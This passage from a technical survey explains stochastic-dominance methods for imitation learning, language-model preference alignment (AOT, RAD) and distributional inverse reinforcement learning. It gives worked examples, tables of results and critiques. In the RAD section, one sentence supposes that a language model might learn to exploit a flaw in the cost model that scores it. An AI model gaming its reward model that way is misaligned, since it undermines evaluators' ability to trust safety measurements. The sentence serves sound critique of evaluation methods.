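When the experts used memory, RS-BC did better than cloning after only 20 demonstrations (0.081 against 0.099). With 80 it reached 0.038, which was better than cloning achieved with 10,000. How much worse cloning did varied widely across problems, as expected, since a random expert may depend heavily on the past or hardly at all. Lazzati and Metelli report that Markovian policies were at a larger disadvantage in tasks of 20 steps.

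RS-BC and RS-KT need the reward, while both baselines work without it. When the expert was Markovian, this extra input only divided the data more finely, and ordinary cloning did best at every sample size. Its lead was clearest with few demonstrations. With 20, it scored 0.085 against 0.102 for RS-BC (lower is better). Ordinary cloning is therefore the better choice when there is good reason to think that the expert reacts only to the current state.

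The coarse grid, with θ = 0.5, rounds every reward to 0, 0.5 or 1. RS-BC still did better than cloning, because it copies the expert's actual choices and the rounding affects only its record of past rewards. RS-KT did worse than cloning, and its error barely fell with more data, from 0.109 after 300 demonstrations to 0.106 after 10,000. It is designed to match the expert's distribution of rounded returns, but with rounding this coarse, the true returns can still be quite different.

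In these small problems RS-KT never beat RS-BC, despite its much better bound. The bound predicts an advantage for RS-KT when there are many states, so Lazzati and Metelli also tried problems with 300 states, five actions and five steps. RS-BC's error barely fell, from 0.169 after 20 demonstrations to 0.166 after 10,000. This is probably because these problems have about 61,000 combinations of state, step and total, more than the 50,000 actions in the 10,000 demonstrations.

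The linear program was too slow at this size, so instead of running all of RS-KT, they measured only the error in its first step, the estimate of the expert's return distribution. That error fell from 0.169 to 0.008. Ignoring rounding, the finished policy's error would be at most twice that, or 0.016. The low error is strong evidence that the demonstrations contain enough information, but the slow linear program shows that computation can become the bottleneck long before data does.

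These problems are much smaller than those in robotics, where states are continuous and a table of counts is impossible. The experts were random policies, so the experiments can't show how much memory real drivers or investors use. For larger tasks, a neural network could take the running total as input along with the state, but the guarantees do not cover that, and Lazzati and Metelli leave practical versions for large or continuous environments to future work.

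### When the reward is unknown

RS-BC needs rewards only for the states and actions in the demonstrations, so it works even if nobody can write down the reward function, as long as the recordings include the rewards. For example, a trading log that lists the profit on each trade would be enough to train it. RS-KT needs the reward everywhere because it has to plan through situations that the expert never entered.

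Suppose instead that the engineer has a list of d candidate rewards and knows that the right one is among them. The learner can then keep a separate running total for each candidate and match the expert's returns under all of them at once. The memory needed grows quickly with d, since with 100 possible totals per candidate, three candidates give a million combinations for every state and step. The bound on the number of demonstrations also grows exponentially with d for RS-BC, but only logarithmically for RS-KT, although RS-KT's linear program becomes exponentially larger.

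With no list at all, the natural goal is to match the expert's return distribution under every possible reward:

minimise over π: the maximum over r of W(returns of π under r, returns of the expert under r)

An exact solution must match the probability of every trajectory, because the decimal reward gives each trajectory its own return, but an approximate solution needs surprisingly little data. Lazzati and Metelli prove that about SAH³ · ln(1/δ)/ε² demonstrations, up to further logarithms, are enough to estimate the expert's return distribution to within ε under every reward at once. If the transition probabilities are known, a policy that fits these estimates as closely as possible has a return distribution within 2ε of the expert's under every reward.

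Their theorem assumes a solver that can find such a policy, and no practical one exists. Without a reward, the history can't be summarized by a running total, so the search has to cover policies that depend on the entire history. Lazzati and Metelli leave open whether even an approximate solution can be computed efficiently.

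## How a dominance loss is computed and trained

RS-KT's linear program was already too slow for problems with 300 states. Engineers train large neural networks by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps to lower a numerical loss. The shortfall can serve as that loss, but dominance itself cannot because it either holds or fails.

### Sorting and pairing returns

To estimate the shortfall, an engineer runs both policies for the same number of episodes, sorts each list of returns and pairs the lists by rank. The estimate is the average amount by which the expert's return exceeds the learner's, counting pairs where the learner's is higher as zero. Suppose the expert's five returns are 8, 5, 10, 6 and 9, and the learner's are 11, 7, 2, 12 and 9. After sorting, the expert's return is higher only in the lowest pair, 5 against 2, so the estimate is 3/5, or 0.6.

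| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's return | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Learner's return | 2 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Expert's lead | 3 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Counted in the shortfall | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated shortfall is 3/5 = 0.6. The learner's excess is 6/5 = 1.2, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8. The learner has the higher average return, 8.2 against 7.6, but it does not dominate the expert because its worst return is lower.

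Without sorting, the result would depend on the order in which the episodes ran. Pairing the returns in their original order gives 8/5 = 1.6, because the learner's worst episode is matched with the expert's best.

Pairing by rank solves a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty. Here, raising a learner's return x to an expert's return y has a penalty of y − x, and lowering it has none. The task is to match each learner return with a different expert return so that the average penalty is as small as possible. The average penalty is 1.6 in the original order and 0.6 when the returns are paired by rank, and no other pairing gives less than 0.6.

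*Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) relies on a general theorem that pairing by rank minimizes the sum of h(x − y) over all pairs whenever h is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases. To see why, take two learner returns x₁ ≤ x₂ and two expert returns y₁ ≤ y₂. Pairing by rank gives the differences x₁ − y₁ and x₂ − y₂, while crossing the pairs gives x₁ − y₂ and x₂ − y₁. The two differences add up to the same number either way, but the crossed ones are at least as far apart, and moving two numbers further apart without changing their total never lowers the sum of h. Uncrossing two pairs therefore never raises the sum, and repeating this puts the whole list in rank order.

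### Penalties and smoothing

The general form of the loss applies a penalty h to the learner's lead at each rank:

loss = the average over ranks i of h(learner's i-th return − expert's i-th return)

The simplest penalty is 1 where the learner is behind and 0 elsewhere. In the example, it gives a loss of 1/5. Raising the learner's worst return from 2 to 4 would leave the loss unchanged, so the loss would provide no gradient for raising it.

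The shortfall uses the hinge penalty, h(x) = max(−x, 0), which has the same slope at every rank where the learner is behind. Melnyk and colleagues expect this penalty to leave violations at only a few ranks if full dominance can't be achieved. Squaring the hinge gives large violations more weight, but the slope then shrinks as a violation does, so many small violations can persist.

A third choice is the logistic penalty, h(x) = log(1 + exp(−βx)), which is smooth and keeps falling slowly after the learner has moved ahead, so it rewards gains as well as penalising shortfalls. With β = 1, a learner that exactly matches the expert has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. A learner that is 0.5 behind at the lowest of five ranks and 5 ahead at the other four has a lower loss, 0.20, although it does not dominate the expert.

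The pairing changes abruptly when two returns swap ranks. One solution is to hold the order fixed while computing each gradient, then sort again. Melnyk and colleagues prove that the resulting bias vanishes as the sample grows if the penalty is smooth enough and the returns are bounded and vary continuously.

Another solution, entropic regularisation, lets each return split its weight among several partners. If Pᵢⱼ is the weight that pairs the learner's return i with the expert's return j, and Cᵢⱼ is the cost of that pairing, the problem becomes

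minimise over P: the sum of Pᵢⱼ · Cᵢⱼ − χ · H(P)

where H(P) is the entropy of the weights and χ sets the amount of smoothing. The best weights have the form Pᵢⱼ = uᵢ · exp(−Cᵢⱼ/χ) · vⱼ. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the factors u and v by rescaling the rows until each learner return has a total weight of 1/n, then rescaling the columns to do the same for the expert's returns, and repeating until both conditions hold. These steps use only multiplication, addition and division, so software can differentiate through them.

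Suppose the learner's returns are 0 and 4 and the expert's are 1 and 3. Pairing them by rank gives an average transport cost of 1/2. With the smoothing parameter χ = 1, 73% of the weight on the learner's 0 is matched to the expert's 1 and 27% to the 3, which raises the cost to 0.77. With χ = 0.1, over 99.99% is matched to the 1, and the cost is almost exactly 1/2. A larger χ gives steadier gradients but a less accurate measure of dominance.

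### AOT: dominance between preferred and rejected answers

The largest tests of these losses have been on language models. Developers commonly fine-tune a model on human preferences, which they collect by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method, an answer's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under a fixed reference model. Training pushes the reward of the preferred answer above that of the rejected one.

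Melnyk and colleagues' method, Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT), makes the reward distribution of all preferred answers dominate that of all rejected answers. For each batch, it sorts the two lists of rewards and applies the logistic penalty at each rank. Without the sorting, this would be DPO's loss. Since AOT does not compare answers prompt by prompt, it also works on data with only one answer per prompt, labelled good or bad. A version for paired data computes the log ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's, and makes the distribution of this ratio under the new model dominate its distribution under the reference model.

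AOT's rewards are log-probabilities that the network computes for recorded answers, so software can differentiate them directly, unlike ordinary returns, which depend on an environment.

Melnyk and colleagues fine-tuned Merlinite-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on about 60,000 pairs of answers. They tested it on AlpacaEval, in which a stronger model judges answers to 805 questions. With GPT-4 as the judge, the two AOT versions scored 31.3% (unpaired) and 29.9% (paired), compared with 27.4% for DPO and 17.1% for the original model. The best of the other methods was IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared penalty, at 27.7%. Over four runs with a cheaper judge, the unpaired version averaged 48.1%, IPO 45.7% and DPO 39.2%. On six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, AOT and DPO differed by about one point or less. Soft sorting, which uses entropic smoothing, did no better overall than ordinary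 sorting.

These results show that a dominance loss can train a large model, but they provide little evidence about its worst answers, because AlpacaEval reports an average success rate. Batches were also small, at most 35 examples per GPU, so the lowest rank represented roughly the worst 3% of rewards. Scores improved as batches grew.

The chosen penalty may also have made AOT behave more like a comparison of means than its name suggests. If the penalty pushed equally hard at all ranks, the loss would depend only on the difference in averages and sorting would have no effect. With β = 0.01, the logistic penalty pushes a rank that is 10 behind only 11% harder than one that is 10 ahead, but it pushes a rank that is 100 behind 2.7 times as hard as one that is 100 ahead. Gaps of either size are possible, since Mroueh (2024), in slides for a talk with the same title as the paper, plots rewards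 on a scale from 0 down to −1,000.

### RAD: a dominance constraint on harmful answers

In March 2026, Chittepu and colleagues applied dominance to the harmfulness of a language model's answers. They started from safe reinforcement learning from human feedback (safe RLHF), which uses people's judgements to train a reward model that scores how helpful an answer is and a cost model that scores how harmful it is. Safe RLHF trains the language model to earn a high reward while keeping its expected cost below a limit, so many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones.

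Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD) replaces this limit with a comparison to the reference model's whole cost distribution. Because lower costs are better, the shortfall, where the new model's quantiles lie below the reference model's, now counts as a gain, and the excess counts as harm.

RAD's objective is

maximise over π: expected reward − β · KL(π, reference), subject to gain ≥ κ

The KL term, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, keeps the new model close to the reference. To enforce the constraint, the program adds λ · (gain − κ) to the objective, raising λ when the gain is below κ and lowering it when the gain is above κ.

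Software cannot differentiate the cost of a generated answer with respect to the network's parameters, so RAD uses REINFORCE, an old reinforcement learning method that samples answers and makes each one more or less likely according to its score. RAD samples two answers per prompt, scores them, computes the quantiles of their costs and uses Sinkhorn's algorithm to compare these with the reference model's quantiles. Ignoring the smoothing, each answer's score is its ordinary reward plus λ times a bonus. The bonus is the fraction of the new model's quantiles that are below the reference model's corresponding quantiles and at or above the answer's own cost.

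This gradient is approximate because Chittepu and colleagues omit a step in the exact gradient of a quantile, which is dividing by the unknown density of costs at that quantile. Density is low in a thin tail, so the omission gives the worst costs less weight than the exact gradient would.

Engineers who care more about the worst answers can multiply the difference at each quantile by a weight w(v), as in a spectral risk measure. Chittepu and colleagues trained a separate model for each of seven weightings, starting from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model they had first fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a set of human judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness, and evaluated on its test prompts. They also tested the models on HarmBench, a collection of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers and not used in training. For HarmBench, they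 used GPT-4o-mini to label the less harmful answer in each pair or mark a tie.

The table shows averages over three training runs. On BeaverTails, the cost model classified 55% of the reference model's answers and 93% of safe RLHF's answers as safe.

| RAD weighting | Weight at quantile v | Safe answers on BeaverTails | HarmBench wins against safe RLHF | HarmBench losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
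| Single quantile | Concentrated near v = 0.9 | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 10 above v = 0.9, otherwise 0 | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Linear | 2v | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Power | 3v² | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | Rises from 0.16 to 3.16 | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| Wang | Rises with v | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |

Chittepu and colleagues conclude that RAD gives more safe answers than safe RLHF, but the uniform and single-quantile versions of RAD gave slightly fewer, and their results varied considerably between runs. The uniform version, the plain dominance constraint, did no better than safe RLHF on HarmBench. The improvement came mainly from giving the tail more weight. The power weighting had the clearest lead. Its win rate was almost ten points higher than its loss rate, and each had a standard deviation of under three points. Against the reference model, every version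 of RAD won at least 67% of comparisons, but safe RLHF also won 68%.

The BeaverTails figures are also weak because the cost model used to train the language models also scored them. If a language model had learned to exploit a flaw in the cost model, this test would not have revealed it. The HarmBench results are stronger evidence because that test used a separate judge and unfamiliar prompts.

Chittepu and colleagues measured helpfulness with the reward model. All versions of RAD were more helpful than the reference. The uniform, Wang, power and exponential versions were about as helpful as safe RLHF, while the CVaR, linear and single-quantile versions were less helpful. The CVaR version also had a higher average cost than safe RLHF but a lower cost in the tail.

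### Rewarding gains or penalising harm

RAD's constraint requires a large total gain but places no limit on harm. Suppose the reference model's cost is always 1, while the new model's cost is 0 in 95% of answers and 20 in the other 5%. The gain is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 and the harm is 0.05 × 19 = 0.95, so both models have an average cost of 1. This is the earlier rare-disaster learner with each return subtracted from 11.

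| New model's cost | Gain | Harm | Average cost | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (95%) or 20 (5%) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 20 |
| 0 (95%) or 2,000 (5%) | 0.95 | 99.95 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always 1 (a copy of the reference) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With κ = 0.9, both dangerous models satisfy the constraint. The model with a constant cost of 0.5 fails it, even though it dominates the reference by having a lower cost every time. During training, the first dangerous model earns a bonus of 0.95 for an answer with a cost of 0, which makes disasters less likely. But answers with costs of 2 and 2,000 both earn no bonus, so the training signal also does nothing to make bad answers less severe.

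Weighting the tail helps only if the weight is concentrated on the quantiles where the harm occurs. With all the weight on the worst 5%, the first dangerous model has a weighted gain of zero and fails the constraint. RAD's experiments weighted the worst 10%, half of which cost 0 in this model. The weighted gain is then 0.5, so the model would satisfy a constraint with κ = 0.5, even though its CVaR over that 10% has risen from 1 to 10.

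Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge this condition. They prove that

new model's risk ≤ reference model's risk − κ + weighted harm

so the promised improvement of κ holds "provided reverse violations vanish", meaning that the harm is zero. They add that harm typically shrinks towards zero during training. Their experiments give some support, since each version of RAD reduced the risk measure that its weights define, relative to the reference. That comparison nets gain against harm, however, so it does not establish that the new model was cheaper at every quantile. The constraint itself does not prevent the failure, and a sufficiently attractive reward for risky answers could cause it.

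The alternative is to limit the harm directly. Harm is zero exactly when the new model dominates the reference, and it grows with the size of a disaster, from 0.95 to 99.95 in the table. The hinge penalty on ranks where a learner falls behind works the same way. But a copy of the reference also has zero harm, so limiting harm alone gives no reason to improve. An engineer could require both zero harm and a gain of at least κ. The gain then equals the reduction in average cost, by the identity that relates the two areas to the means, so the new model must dominate the reference and have an average cost at least κ lower.

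### Training on the largest gap

The search for an undominated policy by Cen and colleagues, described earlier, relies on the largest gap at any threshold instead of a total. They concentrate on second-order dominance, where the gap between a new policy and the current one at threshold t is

E[max(t − new return, 0)] − E[max(t − current return, 0)]

To find the largest gap, the program sorts both samples into one list and keeps running totals as it moves up the list. It then changes the policy to reduce the first term at that gap's threshold. This term involves only returns below the threshold. If the five learner returns in the first table came from the new policy and the expert's from the current one, the largest gap would be 0.6, at any threshold from 5 to 6. Only the learner's return of 2 is below 5, so the policy change would be aimed at raising that return. Because the program uses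 the largest gap, gains at other thresholds cannot offset a severe shortfall at one, whereas they can in RAD's total gain.

For second-order dominance, Cen and colleagues prove that the program finds an approximately undominated solution in a number of steps that grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the margin by which each new policy must improve on the last. The proof assumes that each outcome is a concave function of the parameters, as in choosing a portfolio. Neural networks generally do not satisfy this assumption.

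In one experiment, a program walks across a grid beside a cliff and sometimes slips in a random direction. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for falling. The task was tuned so that a short path along the edge and a safer detour had similar expected returns. Ordinary REINFORCE produced a policy that fell more often than the dominance method's policy. The dominance criterion distinguished between the two policies even though their average returns were almost the same, 0.479 for REINFORCE and 0.484 for the dominance method.

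On image classification, the method's accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of standard training's. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it reduced the average test loss from 0.339 to 0.293, which suggests fewer confident mistakes. Cen and colleagues published the work in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. *Stochastic Dominance Driven First-Order Policy Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kaya, Kaheman and colleagues, 2026) extends the largest-gap approach to returns with several components.

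### Why second-order constraints are easier

Optimisation is easiest when the set of acceptable choices is convex, meaning that any blend of two acceptable choices is also acceptable. First-order dominance does not guarantee this when blending averages the outcomes. Suppose a benchmark pays 0 or 2 with equal probability. Share A pays 2 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and share B pays the reverse. Each share dominates the benchmark because it has the same distribution. A portfolio with half of each always pays 1, so it does not dominate the benchmark, which pays more than 1 half the time. Every other blend also fails, so the only acceptable portfolios are all A and all B.

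The sorting loss also has this problem, even with a convex penalty. It is zero for either share alone, but the half-and-half portfolio has sorted payments of 1 and 1 against the benchmark's 0 and 2, a shortfall of 1/2. A program that moves gradually from one solution to the other must pass through portfolios with a higher loss.

Second-order dominance permits the blend, since risk-averse people prefer a certain 1 to an even chance of 0 or 2. It compares averages of max(t − X, 0), which is a convex function of the outcome X, so the average for a blend of two outcomes is never larger than the same blend of their separate averages. *Higher-Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints in Optimization* (2025) proves that the acceptable set is convex for second and higher orders.

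Norkin and Pichler (2023), in *Portfolio reshaping under 1st order stochastic dominance constraints*, call first-order problems much harder for this reason. The usual exact approach adds yes-or-no variables that record whether each outcome falls below each threshold, which makes the problem a mixed-integer program. Second-order dominance needs only continuous variables and linear constraints. In both formulations, according to *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (2022), the number of added variables grows with the square of the number of outcomes, so 1,000 outcomes can require about a million. Norkin and Pichler instead turn the first-order constraint into a penalty and search for a global optimum. They demonstrate this on portfolios of up to ten assets.

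For policies, the difficulty depends on the unknowns in the optimization problem. If a learner tosses a coin before each episode to choose between two policies, it averages their return distributions rather than their returns. If both policies dominate the expert in the first order, so does this mixture. In a linear program like RS-KT's, whose unknowns are the frequencies of states, running totals and actions, first-order dominance would therefore be an ordinary linear constraint. This no longer holds when the unknowns are the parameters of a neural network, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their return distributions. Second-order dominance is also no longer guaranteed to be a convex constraint in that case.

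## Learning a distribution of rewards through stochastic dominance

The dominance losses described so far compare returns under a reward or cost that the engineer already has. Wu and colleagues use a dominance loss to infer the reward itself from recorded demonstrations. Their method, distributional inverse reinforcement learning (DistIRL), produces a probability distribution of rewards for every state and action, and a risk-aware policy. They presented it in the *Oral 5C Reinforcement Learning* session of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2026. The reviews do not seem to be public, so the only replies to the objections below come from the paper.

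### Why average rewards are not enough

Suppose a mouse can look for food in two places. One always gives a reward of 1, and the other gives 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1. A cautious mouse mostly visits the reliable place.

Expected returns depend only on average rewards, so matching them leaves the variance and skewness of each reward undetermined. If the program also penalises departures from a prior distribution, the variance stays at the prior's value. To explain why the mouse avoids the noisy place, the program then has to infer, incorrectly, a mean below 1.

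Wu and colleagues therefore compare the whole return distributions of the expert and the learner, which change with the variance and skewness of the rewards. It is less clear whether demonstrations contain enough information to determine that variance and skewness.

### The objective

Let q(r | s, a) be the inferred distribution of the reward for action a in state s. To generate a return, the program draws a fresh reward from q at each step and adds up the discounted rewards. The objective uses the excess, the total amount by which the learner's quantiles lie above the expert's:

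maximise over π, minimise over q: excess(π, q) + H(π) + KL(q, prior)

Here H(π) is the policy's entropy, and KL(q, prior) measures how far the inferred reward distribution is from one chosen in advance. The maximisation searches for a policy whose returns beat the expert's, and the minimisation changes the rewards to remove that lead.

GAIL's objective has the same structure. With the signs reversed, GAIL searches for a reward that lowers J_r(π) − J_r(expert), which equals the excess minus the shortfall. DistIRL keeps only the excess.

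Zero excess means the expert's return distribution dominates the learner's, which is a weaker condition than the two distributions matching. If the reward is 1 for everything the expert does and 0 for everything else, even a learner that never acts like the expert has zero excess. Training the policy has to close the remaining gap, and how much it closes depends on the objective the policy maximises.

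Wu and colleagues usually train the policy to maximise its CVaR at 5%. Ignoring the entropy term, if the policy reaches the highest possible CVaR in a problem where it could have copied the expert, its CVaR is at least as high as the expert's. Because the expert dominates, none of the policy's quantiles are above the expert's, so the two must match throughout the worst 5% but can differ elsewhere. For example, an expert who gets 5 in 5% of episodes and 20 in the rest has the same CVaR as a learner that always gets 5, and the excess is zero, although their average returns are 19.25 and 5. If the policy maximised its mean return instead, the same argument would make the two distributions identical.

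### Three updates

Training alternates between three neural networks: a critic, a policy and a reward network.

The critic uses 200 quantiles to estimate the distribution of the return that follows each action. It compares each quantile estimate with a target made of a sampled reward plus the discounted value of a quantile at the next step. The penalty depends on the direction of the error. For the 5% quantile, an estimate that is too high is penalized 19 times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, so the estimate settles where 5% of the targets lie below it.

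This procedure always yields a distribution, but that distribution may be incorrect. Prasad (2026) warns in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* that a model's output can have the form of a return distribution without capturing the environmental uncertainty that matters for a decision. A further difficulty is that DistIRL's critic learns from rewards the program is still inferring.

The policy update applies a fixed distortion risk measure M to the critic's quantiles and favours actions with higher scores:

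π(a | s) is proportional to exp(M(return after taking a in s))

The convergence proof applies the risk measure afresh at each step, which generally gives a different answer from applying it to the whole return.

The reward network outputs the mean, standard deviation and skewness of a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side. Other families of distributions also work. The program samples rewards for the expert's and learner's actions, sorts the resulting returns to estimate the excess, and updates the network to reduce the excess plus the KL term. In the reported settings, the KL term's weight is only 0.01, and the prior is usually a standard normal distribution.

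DistIRL works offline, so the learner never acts in the environment during training. At each recorded state, the program samples an action from the learner's policy and draws a reward for it, then moves to the expert's next recorded state. Suppose the expert takes the main road at a fork, and the learner turns towards a flooded bridge. The computed return includes a reward for the turn, but the later rewards are drawn at states along the main road. The reward network can still learn to penalise the turn, which may be enough to teach the learner what to do at the fork. But the distribution in the loss is not the distribution of returns that the learner would get by driving, and it gives no direct evidence about what the learner would do at the bridge.

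### A reward that explains nothing

Both terms of the reward loss, the excess and the KL term, are at least zero. Setting q equal to the prior for every state and action makes the KL term zero. It also gives every action the same reward distribution, so if all episodes have the same length, the expert and the learner have the same return distribution and the excess is zero too.

This happens for every policy. That leaves only the entropy to maximise, and the policy with the highest entropy chooses its actions uniformly at random. The objective as written therefore has an optimum that contains no information about the expert. Reversing the order of the maximisation and minimisation does not remove this optimum.

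Inverse reinforcement learning has always had a similar problem, because a constant reward makes all behaviour optimal (*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2016). But mean-based objectives can favour an informative reward. Suppose an episode is one choice between A and B, and the expert always chooses A. The table shows the highest value any policy can give each objective, before any penalty on the reward.

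| Reward | Mean-based: J(learner) − J(expert) + entropy | DistIRL: excess + entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for both actions | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 for A, 0 for B | 0.31 | 0.69 |

The minimisation selects the reward that makes the objective lowest. The informative reward lowers the mean-based objective because the expert earns more under it than a learner that sometimes chooses B. In DistIRL's objective, the excess cannot fall below zero, so putting the expert further ahead does not lower the objective, and the informative reward only adds a KL penalty.

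Wu and colleagues derive the loss from Bayes' rule, treating exp(−excess) as proportional to the probability of the demonstrations under a given reward. Converting it to a probability requires dividing by its sum over all possible demonstrations. They treat this sum as a constant and drop it, but it generally depends on the reward, which suggests that the loss is missing this term.

In the example, a constant reward makes demonstrations of A and B equally likely, so the observed choice, A, has probability 50%. With a reward of 1 for A and a learner that chooses at random, a demonstration of B would have an excess of 1/2, so the probability of A is 1/(1 + exp(−1/2)), or 62%. The full formula would therefore favour the informative reward. Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy method keeps the corresponding term, Z(θ).

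The result also depends on drawing a new reward at each step, as DistIRL's program does. If q described uncertainty about one fixed reward function, a draw from the prior would usually give A and B different rewards. A learner that behaved differently from the expert would then sometimes earn more reward than the expert, and the excess would be positive on average.

The program probably avoids the uninformative optimum because it does not optimise the written objective exactly. With a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, the written objective leaves the learner choosing at random, but the program's policy update makes the learner choose A with probability e/(1 + e), or 73%. Before training, the reward network arbitrarily gives some actions higher rewards than others, and the policy update shifts the learner towards those actions. If they are not the expert's, the learner earns more reward than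 the expert, and the next reward update corrects the error.

Sampling noise also helps push the reward toward putting the expert clearly ahead. Even if two samples come from the same distribution, their sorted values differ slightly, so the estimated excess is positive. For two samples of 512 draws from a standard normal distribution, this excess averages about 0.04. A reward that puts the expert clearly ahead removes it, and with a weight of 0.01, the KL penalty for a modest change is smaller than the amount removed.

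In the experiments below, training often produces useful rewards, but the theory does not guarantee this. Wu and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of the reward loss falls to ε after a number of iterations that grows like 1/ε². The gradient is also small at the uninformative optimum, so this result does not rule out training ending there.

### What the fixed risk measure replaces

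The objective as written has the policy maximise its excess over the expert, which gives a weight of 1 to quantiles where the learner's return is higher than the expert's and 0 to the others. These weights depend on both return distributions, so they aren't known in advance, and they jump between 0 and 1 when the sign of the difference changes. Wu and colleagues call exact optimisation intractable for this reason and use the weights of a fixed risk measure instead.

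The substitute can have the opposite effect. We can see this by comparing the rare-disaster learner with an exact copy of the earlier expert, who always gets 10.

| | Always 10 | 11 (95%) or −9 (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Excess over the expert | 0 | 0.95 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 10 | −9 |

Maximising the excess favours the learner with the rare disaster, because the excess includes that learner's gains, which are the best 95% of its outcomes, and excludes its losses. CVaR includes only the remaining 5%, so it favours the safe learner.

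CVaR is the more sensible choice for a cautious expert, but it is better to treat it as a separate assumption about the expert than as an approximation to the original weights. Wu and colleagues justify CVaR by the link between dominance and the full set of distortion risk measures, though they acknowledge that a single measure does not guarantee dominance.

### One noisy goal

The simplest experiment resembles the mouse example. An agent starts at the left edge of a five-by-five grid and can walk to a goal in either right-hand corner. The top goal gives a normally distributed reward with mean 1 and variance 1, and the bottom goal gives a more reliable reward. Wu and colleagues trained a risk-averse agent, which chose the more reliable goal in nine of ten recorded episodes.

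From these episodes, DistIRL identified both goals and assigned a high variance to the noisy one. Bayesian IRL, the comparison method, recovered the average rewards reasonably well, but it overestimated the rewards of some states in the lower left and did not recover the variance.

The demonstrations contained only states and actions, so the program had no data on the rewards at either goal. It inferred the variance from the agent's avoidance of the noisy goal and the assumption that the agent was risk-averse, so a different assumption would have led to a different variance.

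For a normally distributed reward, the average of the worst 5% is the mean minus 2.06 standard deviations, and the average of the worst 50% is the mean minus 0.80 standard deviations. Suppose the reliable goal always pays 1, and ignore the walk to it. Under the policy formula above, an agent that chooses this goal 90% of the time must score it log 9, or about 2.2, higher than the noisy one. The following explanations all predict the same choices:

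| Assumed attitude to risk | Mean of the noisy reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR, worst 5% | 1 | 1.07 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 1 | 2.75 |
| Only the mean matters | −1.2 | Any |

Only the first explanation is close to the truth. The program was given the expert's risk aversion and a symmetric reward distribution, both correct in this experiment. The standard normal prior may also have helped, since it already has the same variance as the noisy goal. A harder test would use a goal with a different variance, without giving the program the expert's attitude to risk.

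### Uncertain rewards and random rewards

Wu and colleagues present the missing variance as a failure of Bayesian IRL, but variance in Bayesian IRL usually measures the observer's uncertainty about a single reward function. A Bayesian method starts with a prior over reward functions and uses the demonstrations to find which remain plausible. The variance of the noisy goal, by contrast, is how much the reward changes from visit to visit.

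Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this distinction explicit. They assume that the expert chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably she picks the best action. Their method finds a distribution of plausible Q-values and converts them into rewards:

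R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ · E[highest Q* available in the next state]

The method allows random rewards, but the expert's choices depend only on Q*, which depends only on average rewards. The demonstrations therefore contain no information about the rest of the reward distribution. So a Bayesian method that finds little variance at the noisy goal may be right about the quantity it estimates. Its uncertainty is useful for other purposes, such as deciding where to ask the expert for another demonstration.

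The same reasoning applies to a risk-averse expert. If her choices depend on the score M of each action, the demonstrations can determine at most those scores. For CVaR at 5%, a constant reward of −1.06 has the same score as a normal reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so a single choice cannot distinguish them. The best 95% of outcomes do not affect her choice. Any skewness the program infers must therefore come from choices in other situations, the assumed family of distributions, the prior, or the details of training.

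*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that, without further restrictions, demonstrations determine the reward only up to an arbitrary value function. For any choice of state values V(s), there is a reward function that fits both those values and the expert's policy. Random rewards add to this ambiguity because an observer has to infer a whole distribution of rewards for each action.

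The experimental comparison is also hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues cite several methods for their Bayesian baseline, including one by Chan and van der Schaar. Bajgar and colleagues point out that this method greatly understates uncertainty about the reward because it relies on a single estimate of the Q-values. In a later experiment, Wu and colleagues instead equate Bayesian IRL with a version of DistIRL that matches means. A poor result for either method would not show that Bayesian methods in general estimate uncertainty about the reward badly.

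Uncertainty about a fixed reward and randomness in the reward between visits also affect returns differently. Suppose a reward has a standard deviation of 1 and an episode has 100 undiscounted steps. The return has a standard deviation of 10 if each step draws a new reward independently, but 100 if one unknown reward applies to every step.

DistIRL treats the rewards of different state-action pairs as independent, which Wu and colleagues list as a limitation. Real rewards often share a cause, such as a wet floor that makes every step riskier for a walking robot. Treating these rewards as independent would make very bad episodes look rarer than they are.

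*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* also learns a reward distribution to train cautious policies, using people's preferences between pairs of trajectories. It is mainly concerned with uncertainty about trajectories that appear in few comparisons, which is closer to the Bayesian meaning of variance.

### Mouse behaviour and dopamine

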